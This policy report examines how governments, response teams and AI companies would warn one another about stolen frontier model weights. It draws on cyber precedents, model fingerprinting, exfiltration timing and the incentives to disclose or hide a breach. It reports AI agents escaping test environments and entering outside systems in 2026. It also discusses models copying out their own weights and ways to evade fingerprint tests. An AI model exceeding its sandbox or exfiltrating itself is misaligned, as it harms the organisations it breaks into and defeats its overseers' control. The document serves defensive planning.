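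The G20 has some advantages over the Global Mechanism for this purpose. It brings together heads of government, and its members include the United States, China, France and the EU, so it covers most of the places where a frontier model could be stolen. It also has far fewer members than the UN, which makes agreement easier. But countries such as Nauru would have no seat and could be among the last to hear of a theft unless the members agreed to warn non-members too.

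"Disclosure of incidents" could mean that companies disclose to their own government, that governments disclose to each other, or that both disclose to the public. "Incidents" might cover only harm that a model has caused, as in California's law, or also the theft of a model that has not yet caused harm. If the drafters want the Compact to cover weight breaches, they should name such breaches and say which governments must be notified and how soon.

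Britain would also need a way to find out when weights are stolen from its own developers. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. If that happens, Britain could promise to tell other countries about weight breaches while it still has no AI-specific law requiring companies to report them.

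## How allied cyber response teams warn one another

National response teams warn each other every day, though no treaty requires it. A team in one country calls a team in another because the two have worked together before and each expects the other to return the favour. Close allies can hear of an attack within hours this way, while a country without such ties may not hear of it until it is public.

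### Who talks to whom

The largest of these networks is FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Response teams set it up in 1990, after early internet worms had left them struggling to reach one another. It has hundreds of members in more than 100 countries, including national CSIRTs, companies and universities. To join, a team needs existing members to vouch for it as sponsors. Members get a directory of teams, mailing lists and an annual conference, but they have no duty to warn anyone.

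TF-CSIRT in Europe and APCERT in the Asia-Pacific region do similar work on a smaller scale. TF-CSIRT accredits teams that meet its standards, and APCERT runs a yearly drill. Some teams also sign agreements with each other. The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea, all APCERT members, signed one in 2011. If an American ally wanted to warn China about stolen weights without involving diplomats, Japan's team would be well placed to do so.

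The Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) share far more. They have exchanged intercepted communications since the early Cold War, and in every member except the United States, the national cyber centre is part of the agency that does the intercepting. A British analyst might learn of a theft from the thief's own messages. If the developer hasn't noticed the theft, this could be the only warning.

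NATO's cyber centre protects the alliance's own networks and exchanges threat information with the 32 member countries. Member governments can also discuss an attack at the political level through NATO. The alliance includes many European countries outside the Five Eyes, but not Japan, South Korea or Singapore, which all matter to the AI industry.

### From detection to a public advisory

Suppose the security staff of a Danish shipping company find an intruder on a file server. They tell the Danish CSIRT, which studies the evidence and realises that companies in other countries run the same vulnerable software. Before it warns anyone abroad, it has to decide how widely the recipients may share the warning.

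Organisations classify secrets under different and sometimes incompatible systems, as Kopriva (2022) notes in *TLP 2.0 is here*, so response teams use a simpler set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. A British infrastructure-security body created it in 1999, and FIRST took over standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the last column applies them to a weight breach.

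| Label | Who may see the information | What it could cover after a weight breach |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Who the home state suspects |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The first notice of the theft |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Warnings to other AI developers and data centres |
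| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Indicators of compromise |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A public advisory |

The first notice of a weight breach would be hard to label. Under RED, the official who opens the message can't tell a colleague. AMBER+STRICT lets the official's team see it but not the national AI institute, which is usually a separate organisation. Plain AMBER allows wider sharing than a cautious developer might like, because a national team's "clients" include all the organisations it serves. But a recipient can share beyond a label's limits with the sender's explicit permission, so the home state could choose AMBER+STRICT and, in the same message, permit sharing with the AI institute.

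The labels depend on trust. FIRST says they are not a formal classification scheme and are not meant to affect freedom of information laws. A home state would therefore need a separate, classified channel for anything that came from spies or intercepted messages. It would also want to know whether a journalist in the receiving state could obtain the notice through a freedom of information request.

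After choosing a label, the Danish team contacts the partners it trusts most by phone or encrypted email. The message can be a few lines long, since its purpose at this stage is to get people looking.

The indicators of compromise come next, in a machine-readable format such as STIX. Many teams exchange them through MISP, an open-source sharing platform. A Norwegian bank can load the list and search months of its own logs for the same intruder without anyone retyping an address. After a weight theft, the address of the server that received the files would work well as an indicator. A fingerprint of the weight files would be less useful, because changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint.

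The last step is often a joint public advisory. One agency drafts it and agencies in other countries add their names, a practice called "co-sealing". For example, CISA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber centres co-sealed an information sheet published by the NSA. A company is more likely to act on advice that carries its own government's name. But every agency has to approve the text, so a joint advisory usually arrives well after the private warnings.

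### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the updates. Wired later reported that the US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from its copy of Orion that May, but the investigators it called in didn't find the cause.

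The American security company FireEye found the backdoor because the same intruders had broken into its network. On 8 December 2020 FireEye announced that the intruders had stolen the hacking tools it used to test its clients' defences. It told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and published its findings the next day, with indicators that anyone could use to detect the backdoor. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion that night.

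Most governments learned of the backdoor from a company's website, though American agencies may have warned their closest allies privately in those few days. Microsoft soon identified more than 40 customers that the intruders had chosen for deeper attacks. About a fifth were outside the United States, in countries including Belgium, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. American and British agencies published a joint advisory on the SVR's methods on 7 May 2021, almost five months after FireEye's report.

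FireEye's announcement of 8 December is probably the nearest precedent for a notice about stolen weights. The company disclosed the theft of tools that others could use against anyone, although it had seen no sign of their use. It also published more than 300 countermeasures for recognising and blocking them. An AI developer would find it much harder to provide such countermeasures. FireEye's tools were a fixed set of programs, whereas a model can write new attack code each time, so a rule that detects one version may miss the next.

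### The Exchange Server attacks

A few weeks later, a private warning from Microsoft to security companies may have made an attack worse. On 5 January 2021 a researcher in Taiwan told Microsoft about serious flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Hackers were already using the flaws. The American security company Volexity discovered this and told Microsoft in early February. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 9 March. On 23 February it gave technical details to security companies in a partner programme so that they could prepare their products. Within days many more attackers were breaking into Exchange servers, and Microsoft brought the fix forward to 2 March.

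Microsoft investigated whether one of the programme's roughly 80 partners, some of them Chinese, had leaked the details, but it never publicly confirmed a leak. The people who ran the email servers, many of them in small businesses and local governments, heard about the flaws only when the fix came out, by which time attackers had a head start. One victim was the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, which had to take its email offline. On 19 July the United States, Britain, the EU and NATO publicly linked the attacks to China, which denied involvement.

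Microsoft had good reason to share details early, because its partners could use them to protect customers. A home state could likewise decide whether to share each detail about stolen weights by asking whether the recipient could use it. A hosting company searching for the thief's server needs the server's address, for example, but doesn't need to know which model the thief took.

### How the United States has warned others about distillation

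The closest any government has come to a public notice about stolen weights is the series of American warnings about distillation.

On 23 April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised in a memo that the government would alert American AI companies to the threat and help them coordinate. The next day the State Department cabled American diplomatic posts around the world, instructing them to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with foreign officials, according to Satter's (2026) report for Reuters. The department sent a separate message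 for its diplomats to deliver in Beijing.

An embassy can reach a government that has no trusted CSIRT, so a cable is useful for spreading a warning widely but poor for keeping it secret. Reuters had seen this one by the day it went out. The cable was also partly a warning against rival products, since one stated purpose was to alert countries to the risks of using models distilled from American ones. Foreign officials might reasonably treat it as advice from a competitor. If Washington later sent an urgent warning about stolen weights in the same format, some of them might dismiss it as another commercial complaint.

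Lawfare, an American national security publication, compared the White House's plan with the measures that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and mocked the cable as a "strongly worded letter". That criticism is fair if the aim is to deter China, but a warning can still help the country that receives it, even if the thief ignores it.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory that is closer to what a CSIRT could use. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the models that companies targeted and the skills they extracted, such as coding and legal work, and describes how the companies disguised their requests. It recommends that American developers detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence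 with each other. A notice on stolen weights could follow the same layout, with a section on what the model can do in place of the list of extracted skills.

The agencies were also careful about blame, writing that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A home state would need to be just as careful in the first days after a weight theft.

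The advisory carried the label CLEAR, so anyone could pass it on. Within two days WaterISAC, an American information-sharing body for water companies, had sent it to its members. WaterISAC's analyst wrote in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the advice was for AI developers and outside the water sector's usual concerns, but suggested that utilities ask their AI suppliers how they detect abuse. A public notice about stolen weights would probably spread as easily, but most recipients would need someone to explain what it meant for them.

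Although the agencies called for sharing with "allied nations", no foreign agency co-sealed the advisory. The United States was still working with its partners. *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026), published the same day, reported on advice that CISA and the FBI had issued with foreign cyber agencies. The allies may not have wanted to accuse China, or Washington may not have asked them to join the advisory. Either way, a receiving state can't count on a joint advisory when the subject is American AI.

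The pace would also be a problem. American AI companies disclosed large-scale distillation in February 2026, according to Just Security, and the detailed government advisory came seven months later. By contrast, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax, one of the six Chinese companies, redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A late warning can still help a developer block distillation, but it may come too late to protect weights, which a thief needs to copy only once.

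### What AI companies tell each other

SecureWorld also argues that rival AI companies have no established mechanism for sharing this kind of intelligence. That overlooks the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and through which some of its members agreed to share information on Chinese espionage. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum sets out three kinds of information it handles:

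- vulnerabilities, such as ways to make a model ignore its safeguards;
- threats of unauthorised access to models, including indicators of compromise;
- dangerous capabilities, such as skills useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A weight theft involves the last two. The victim could give the other developers the intruder's network addresses and methods within hours, and their engineers would understand them without a briefing. This may be the fastest way to stop a second theft. The same companies already discuss which capabilities are dangerous, so they could also help describe the capabilities the thief now has.

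Sharing through the Forum can't replace notifying governments, because the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting and its members choose what to share. The Forum also warns against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. The concern is understandable, because a lawyer who thinks a message to rivals might start a 24-hour reporting deadline will tell the engineers not to send it.

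### Who can judge a weight breach

A CSIRT probably can't tell whether a stolen model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart may already know, because they test frontier models for such abilities, often before release.

These institutes have their own international network, launched in November 2024 by ten members including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its name now refers to measurement and evaluation, which describes its work better. The members compare ways of testing models and run joint tests. They know each other and use the same technical terms, so a British tester could quickly explain a model's abilities to a Japanese one. But the network was not designed for emergency communication, and China isn't a member.

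Response teams differ in security clearance as much as in expertise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of an intelligence agency, so its staff can read secret reports about a suspected thief. Austria's CERT.at belongs to the company that runs the .at internet domain, and Japan's JPCERT/CC is an independent non-profit. Neither would normally be the right place to send another country's intelligence.

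So a CSIRT would have to pass questions about the model to an AI institute and questions about the thief to an intelligence service. It should still receive the first call, because CSIRTs are used to urgent messages from abroad and know how to authenticate them. The handover is the weak point, because an official on a night shift needs to know whom to call at the AI institute. Governments could give CSIRTs that number before a theft happens.

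The United States has the beginnings of such a team. In October, NIST's AI centre, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA published the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Between them, the three cover testing, intelligence and incident response. Both centres now have "super intelligence" in their names (NSA press release, 2026). The steps they list for after an incident include coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also tell developers to watch for ways an AI agent could copy model weights.

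However, these practices are for incidents in which an AI system does something significant that nobody told it to do. The agencies distinguish these from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its data is the target. The practices would cover a model copying out its own weights without being told to, but not a spy stealing them. The agencies also treat a model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed", so a hacker tricking a model into sending out its own weights would count as a cybersecurity incident.

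That kind of theft better fits an earlier procedure for AI cybersecurity incidents from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other agencies. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes checklists for sharing information among the partners and a web form for voluntary reports. A developer may not know in the first hours whether a person or a model moved the files, and shouldn't have to find out before choosing a form. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

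### Dependence on the United States

Many frontier developers are American, so the first warning of a large share of possible thefts would have to come from the US government. CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025, is the agency most likely to send it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, says CISA now issues fewer alerts. He blames lower staffing and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The NSA and FBI could still call their foreign partners, but they have fewer ties with civilian CSIRTs than CISA does.

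The law behind much American sharing is also in doubt. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share threat indicators with each other or the federal government. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

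DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. Roll Call reports that he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

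So far the damage seems limited. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in how companies share, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones from starting. He would also like Congress to add distillation to the law's definitions. That change matters less for stolen weights, because the Act already counts a description of the information taken in an incident as a threat indicator. But the Act doesn't protect a company that shares with a foreign government, so an American developer's lawyers would have a reason to want an American agency, rather than the developer, to call Britain's cyber centre.

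American law also applies to FIRST, because it is a US non-profit. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 after the United States tightened export controls. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

Keeping rivals out helps allies speak frankly to each other, and it makes sense when a rival is the likely thief. It makes less sense if a criminal gang took the weights or the model copied itself out, because Russia and China would then be at risk too, and the server holding the copy might be on their territory. A government that had cut its working ties with them would have to contact them through diplomats or the UN directory.

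Poorer countries can miss early warnings even when nobody excludes them. Teams earn these warnings by attending conferences and returning favours, and a CSIRT with four employees may not have time for either. FIRST pays for some teams from poorer countries to take part, but a place on a mailing list doesn't bring the private calls that close partners get. If weights were stolen from an American developer, Britain would probably hear within hours, much of the EU within days, and a country like Nauru only through press reports.

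## What a receiving state can do with news of stolen weights

A government that receives an ordinary cyber warning can usually act on it the same day. The usual steps are also worth taking after a weight theft, but the thief still has the model, and other governments have fewer good ways to respond to that.

### Why ordinary cyber warnings are useful

After a warning from abroad, companies can patch the flaw, block the attacker's addresses and search old logs, mostly at little cost. A firewall can automatically check traffic against a list of addresses, so even a company with no specialist staff gets some protection. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023) adds that a domain-filtering service can protect all its users, including those who never saw the warning.

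Some indicators stay useful longer than others. Paine et al. rank them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) are the easiest to change. Addresses and domain names are a little harder, since the attacker has to find a new provider or register a new name. The attacker's methods are the hardest. Defenders also need context, such as when someone last saw the attacker use an address, to decide whether to block it or just watch it.

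A warning helps only if the recipient acts on it. In March 2017 the US government warned companies about a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used web software package. The credit agency Equifax received the warning but left one system unpatched, and in May attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people.

### Warning of a break-in and warning of a lost capability

A notice about stolen weights has to combine two warnings. The first covers how the intruder broke in and what traces they left. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published days after the company detected AI agents in its systems, is a fairly typical example. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and promised to contact anyone affected. A customer can act on such a notice by replacing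 a password or key, and may then have little else to do.

The capability warning covers what someone outside the developer's control can now do with the model, which no patch can reverse. Gomez and colleagues divide the reversibility of an incident into containing it, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. After a weight theft, the developer may restore its own systems within days but never contain the stolen copy.

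The two warnings also suit different recipients. The break-in warning is most useful to other AI developers, data centres and users of the same software, though much of it goes out of date once the intruder changes servers. The capability warning is relevant to anyone the thief might attack, until defences improve or an equally capable model is freely available and the stolen copy gives the thief little extra.

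### Recognising a copy

The simplest way to recognise stolen weights is to compare file fingerprints. This works if the police find an unaltered copy on a seized disk or a criminal posts the original files for sale. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so the method fails once the thief fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) or re-encodes it. For example, if the thief stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, the model behaves much as before but none of the fingerprints match.

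Comparing the weights' numerical values tolerates more changes, but a thief can defeat that as well. *FNF* (2026) describes how reordering and rescaling a model's weights can disguise it without affecting its answers. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reordering on Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, a direct comparison of the original with the reordered copy scored 0.04.

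The paper's own method runs both models on the same 200 texts, records how strongly each layer changes the information passing through it, and compares the two patterns, so it doesn't depend on where the numbers are stored. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match. In a test on 56 models from seven families, the method correctly identified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. It also worked after fine-tuning, compression or reordering. However, the largest model in that test had 14 billion parameters (individual weights), and frontier models are probably far larger.

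For a model with a trillion parameters, this kind of fingerprint takes up about 0.14 megabytes, so a home state could send it by email. However, the 200 texts must stay secret. When Tang and colleagues trained models to evade the test, the models easily learned to avoid matching on texts the attacker knew, but they still matched on the owner's secret ones. Texts sent to 26 governments could easily leak. Because the fingerprints are small, the developer could prepare different texts for each government, so that a leak from one would not spoil the test for the others. This seems feasible because the method worked with five different collections of text, though the study didn't try it.

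Whoever runs the test also needs access to the suspect model's internals. If investigators have only a seized disk, they could use the method in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which works from the stored weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that such methods may be costly or impractical for very large models.

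Recognising a model from its answers alone would be more useful, because a thief may sell access through a website. *Stemma* (2026) offers a way to do this, but assumes that the site's operator doesn't detect, filter or alter the answers to test questions, although a thief would have every reason to do so. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead tests text for statistical links to the original model's training run, so the thief has less to filter.

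Developers can also mark a model before any theft so that they can recognise it later. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes doing this by training a secret question and answer into the model. In tests reported in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marks embedded in the weights survived compression and further training. The watermarks that some companies put in their models' text are less useful, because separate software usually adds them as the model writes, and a thief can leave that software out.

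All of these methods require a suspect model to test. They could confirm that a model sold in Singapore came from a developer in Paris, but they can't find a copy that an intelligence service runs secretly in its own data centre.

### Alerting hosting and computing providers

If the home state passes on the address of the server that received the files, the hosting company can suspend the server and preserve its disks for the police. This is probably the most useful thing another country can do in the first hours, and it requires no knowledge of AI.

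Finding a copy that is already running is much harder. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs about a terabyte of memory. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes, can just hold it. Many customers of large cloud companies rent that much, so the hardware alone wouldn't identify the thief. A thief running thousands of copies would be easier to spot, unless the thief was a state with its own data centres.

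A thief could run stolen weights on machines hijacked from a cloud company's existing customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals have been hijacking companies' access to AI models, costing some victims more than $100,000 in a day. In October, intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted development machines for Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, and used those machines to run an unauthorised program. Cloud companies should therefore look for sudden, unexplained use by existing customers as well as for suspicious new customers.

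Cloud companies may still miss misuse of their platforms, because they generally leave the security of customers' programs to the customers. In July, the escaped OpenAI agents also got into Modal Labs, a cloud company for AI work, through a security gap in code that a customer was running there. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the breach involved no flaw in Modal's own systems.

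### Preparing for what the model can do

A government's preparations should depend on what the stolen model is good at. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the government can shorten patching deadlines and disconnect systems that no longer receive updates. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, the government can ask companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers more strictly.

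These measures help no matter who stole the weights, but most are slow, and governments have reasons to take them even without a warning. A warning is mainly useful for showing which to take first. A hospital can't act on news that "a powerful model" has been stolen, but it can act if it learns that the model can break into a particular kind of remote-access software on its own.

Because the developer still has the original, it could also give trusted teams in the receiving state access to the model, so they can look for flaws in their own systems that the thief would find with the stolen copy. This would be an advantage over most other thefts, provided the teams can fix flaws as fast as they find them. Little research exists on how well any of this works after a theft. RAND considered planning for harm after exfiltration important but left it out of its study.

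### Raising security at other laboratories

Few states have frontier AI developers, but those that do should warn them immediately. RAND's most urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running programmes to detect insider threats. RAND thought a company could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if it made them a priority.

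A laboratory can't wait a year in an emergency, but it can start parts of the work at once. It can replace its passwords and keys, delete forgotten copies, suspend access for staff who don't need it, and search for the intruder's traces. It can also slow the connections between the machines that hold weights and the outside world, so that copying the weights out takes longer. RAND suggested physical limits of this kind as a longer-term measure.

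### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

The reporting deadlines in NIS2 and the AI Act's code of practice range from 24 hours to five days after the company becomes aware of the incident, which may be well after the copying starts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that alerts at Uber, one of the customers affected by the breach, never fired because the attacker logged in with valid credentials. The table shows how much of the model the attacker has copied by each deadline if nobody intervenes.

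| Speed | Copying time before the company notices | Copied by the 24-hour deadline | By the 72-hour deadline | By the five-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1 hour | All | All | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 2 days | 32% | 54% | 76% |
| 10 megabits per second | 5 days | 65% | 86% | All |

In practice, a developer that sees its weights leaving should cut the connection itself, without waiting for any government. A notice to another state can interrupt a theft in only a few situations:

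- The thief has parked the files on a server in the receiving state and hasn't moved them on.
- The same intruder is still copying weights from a second developer, which hasn't noticed.
- The files are leaving from a machine abroad that the developer can't shut down itself.

Slow copying makes all three more promising. If a thief is three days into a nine-day copy of the second developer's model, a warning that takes another day to arrive could still keep more than half of it from being copied. On a fast connection, the warning would come too late. A server at a hosting company can easily send a terabyte onward in a couple of hours, so even a 24-hour deadline is useful only if the thief waits, and the authorities in the home state also need time to pass the report on.

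These times are also only estimates. A thief who compresses the model to half a byte per parameter halves them, and one who uses several connections can reduce them further. An insider can carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. In that case the notice can only help others prepare, unless the police find the insider before the drive changes hands.

Interrupting a copy halfway is still worthwhile, because a model with half its layers missing won't run properly. The thief might be able to repair it with further training. Some of the models Tang and colleagues tested came from a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had cut to 1.3 billion parameters and then trained further. But a thief couldn't choose which parts to keep, as those researchers did, and would have only what arrived before the connection closed.

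### What a useful notice contains

A notice should let the recipient act on the break-in and judge the lost capability, even if some of its entries are still "unknown".

| Item | What it helps the recipient decide | When the developer is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including its version and size | Who can assess it, and what hardware could run it | Usually on the first day |
| Its measured dangerous capabilities | Which defences to strengthen | Before the theft, if it has tested the model |
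| Whether the weights were encrypted, and whether the thief could have the keys | How urgent the danger is | Within hours or days |
| How complete the copy is | Whether the thief can run the model now or may come back for the rest | Sometimes only after weeks |
| Indicators of compromise, with dates and context | What to block, search for and seize | A few within hours, more later |

The capability results should come from a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because the thief can train the refusals away. The developer should also list the tests it hasn't run. Otherwise a recipient could mistake an untested model for a safe one, especially if the model is still in training.

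Encryption can make a theft almost harmless if the keys are safe. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so an intruder who copied it from a working machine may have a usable version. RAND therefore recommends confidential computing, which protects weights during use. It is harder to put in place than the other urgent measures.

Whether the stolen weights are complete may take longest to establish. Fireworks discovered the first of its October breaches on the 6th and soon disclosed that someone had misused its credentials. It did not add until 9 November, 34 days after the discovery, that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The phrase could mean half-trained models or partial copies. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*,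 an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) took it to mean unfinished weights. A government would need to know which, and sooner than that.

The home state should send its notice in stages, as companies do under NIS2. It could send the indicators and the model's name on the first day, add the capability results once it has checked them, and correct the entry on completeness as the investigation goes on.

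## Why companies and states report breaches or keep them quiet

Another country learns of stolen weights only if two parties choose to pass on the news. The developer first decides whether to tell its government, and its main worries are money, lawsuits and reputation. That government, which worries more about secrets and alliances, then decides whether to tell other governments. Laws can push both to report, but they work best when outsiders could discover a failure to report.

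### What a company risks by reporting

Investors react badly to news of serious attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with those they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the withheld ones. Some of that gap may be investors punishing the secrecy, but it also fits the simpler explanation that managers hide the worst attacks. The researchers estimated that managers disclose once investors already see about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. Investors might have no reason to suspect a theft of AI weights.

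Yahoo's case shows how disclosing a breach can look more expensive to a manager than staying silent. In 2014, hackers working with Russian intelligence stole data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. Yahoo's security staff knew within days, but the company told the public only in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. After Yahoo disclosed this breach and an even larger one, Verizon cut its price by $350 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later fined Yahoo's successor $35 million for not disclosing the 2014 breach sooner. Lawsuits added to the cost, but the fine alone, a tenth of the price cut, would have done little to deter silence.

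Executives also have personal reasons to report breaches. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstruction and concealing a crime for hiding a 2016 breach from regulators.

Reporting has other drawbacks for an AI developer. Other attackers learn that the company's defences can be beaten, possibly while the flaw is still open. If the company has published a promise about how well it protects its weights, reporting the breach may amount to admitting that it broke the promise. A receiving state would also want a description of the stolen model's size and hardware needs, which would be useful to rival developers.

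OpenAI has already had to decide whether to disclose a breach. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models, so this wasn't a weight breach. But the company relied on its own judgment of who the hacker was, which an intelligence service would have been better able to check.

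### How much goes unreported

Nobody can count secret breaches directly, and surveys depend on honest answers. The FBI avoided both problems for one ransomware gang, Hive, when it secretly entered the gang's network in July 2022 and could see whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement, according to Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time. The FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims under attack, so contacting the authorities could be very useful.

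Ransomware is hard to hide because it stops people working, which suggests that companies report quieter thefts even less often. But many of Hive's victims were much smaller than a frontier AI developer and had no legal department to tell them about reporting duties.

Mandatory reporting brings in more reports. Britain's data protection regulator received about 14,000 reports of personal data breaches in roughly the first year of the EU's data protection regulation, up from about 3,300 in an earlier year (*GDPR: One Year On*, 2019). The comparison has no control group, and some companies probably reported trivial breaches to be safe. Fewer than 0.5% of the cases the regulator closed led to an improvement plan or a fine, so companies may fear punishment more than the risk warrants.

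There is less evidence that reporting reduces harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009 across American states, which adopted disclosure laws at different times. It found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1% on average. Part of this modest reduction may have come from customers who heard about a breach and watched their accounts, and people threatened by a stolen model have no equally simple precaution.

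Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, a regulator couldn't tell from statistics that one of them had kept a breach quiet. It would have to rely on inspections, intelligence or employees willing to come forward.

### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers revealed that their AI agents had left test environments and entered outside systems. None of these incidents was a known theft of weights, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three it covers. Even so, these incidents are the best recent evidence of how AI companies behave when they have something embarrassing to disclose.

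| Date | Who spoke | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | An AI agent had broken into its systems; it didn't know which model |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | Its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Anthropic | Three affected organisations and Irregular, a testing company | Its models had entered the three organisations' systems |
| 29 July | Irregular | OpenAI | OpenAI models had also entered outside systems during Irregular's tests |
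| 30 July | Anthropic | The public | The three incidents |
| 3 August | Britain's AI Security Institute | OpenAI | An OpenAI model had exceeded the limits of the institute's tests |
| 4 August | OpenAI | The public | The incidents at Irregular and the institute |
| 5 August | Meta | The public | Its model had entered one organisation's systems |
| 18 September | Google | The public | Its model had entered three companies' systems |

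Irregular also ran the tests behind Google's and Meta's incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular traced all four companies' cases to the same issue and told the developers concerned in late July. OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular, and Meta spoke publicly the next day. Google took about seven weeks. It had felt that it didn't have to disclose the incident publicly, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that by then Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

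In August, Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly before doing so itself, although Google had not yet commented. A cloud company that noticed a customer's weights leaving might well also wait for the customer to speak first, so a government may not hear of a theft even if a second company knows about it.

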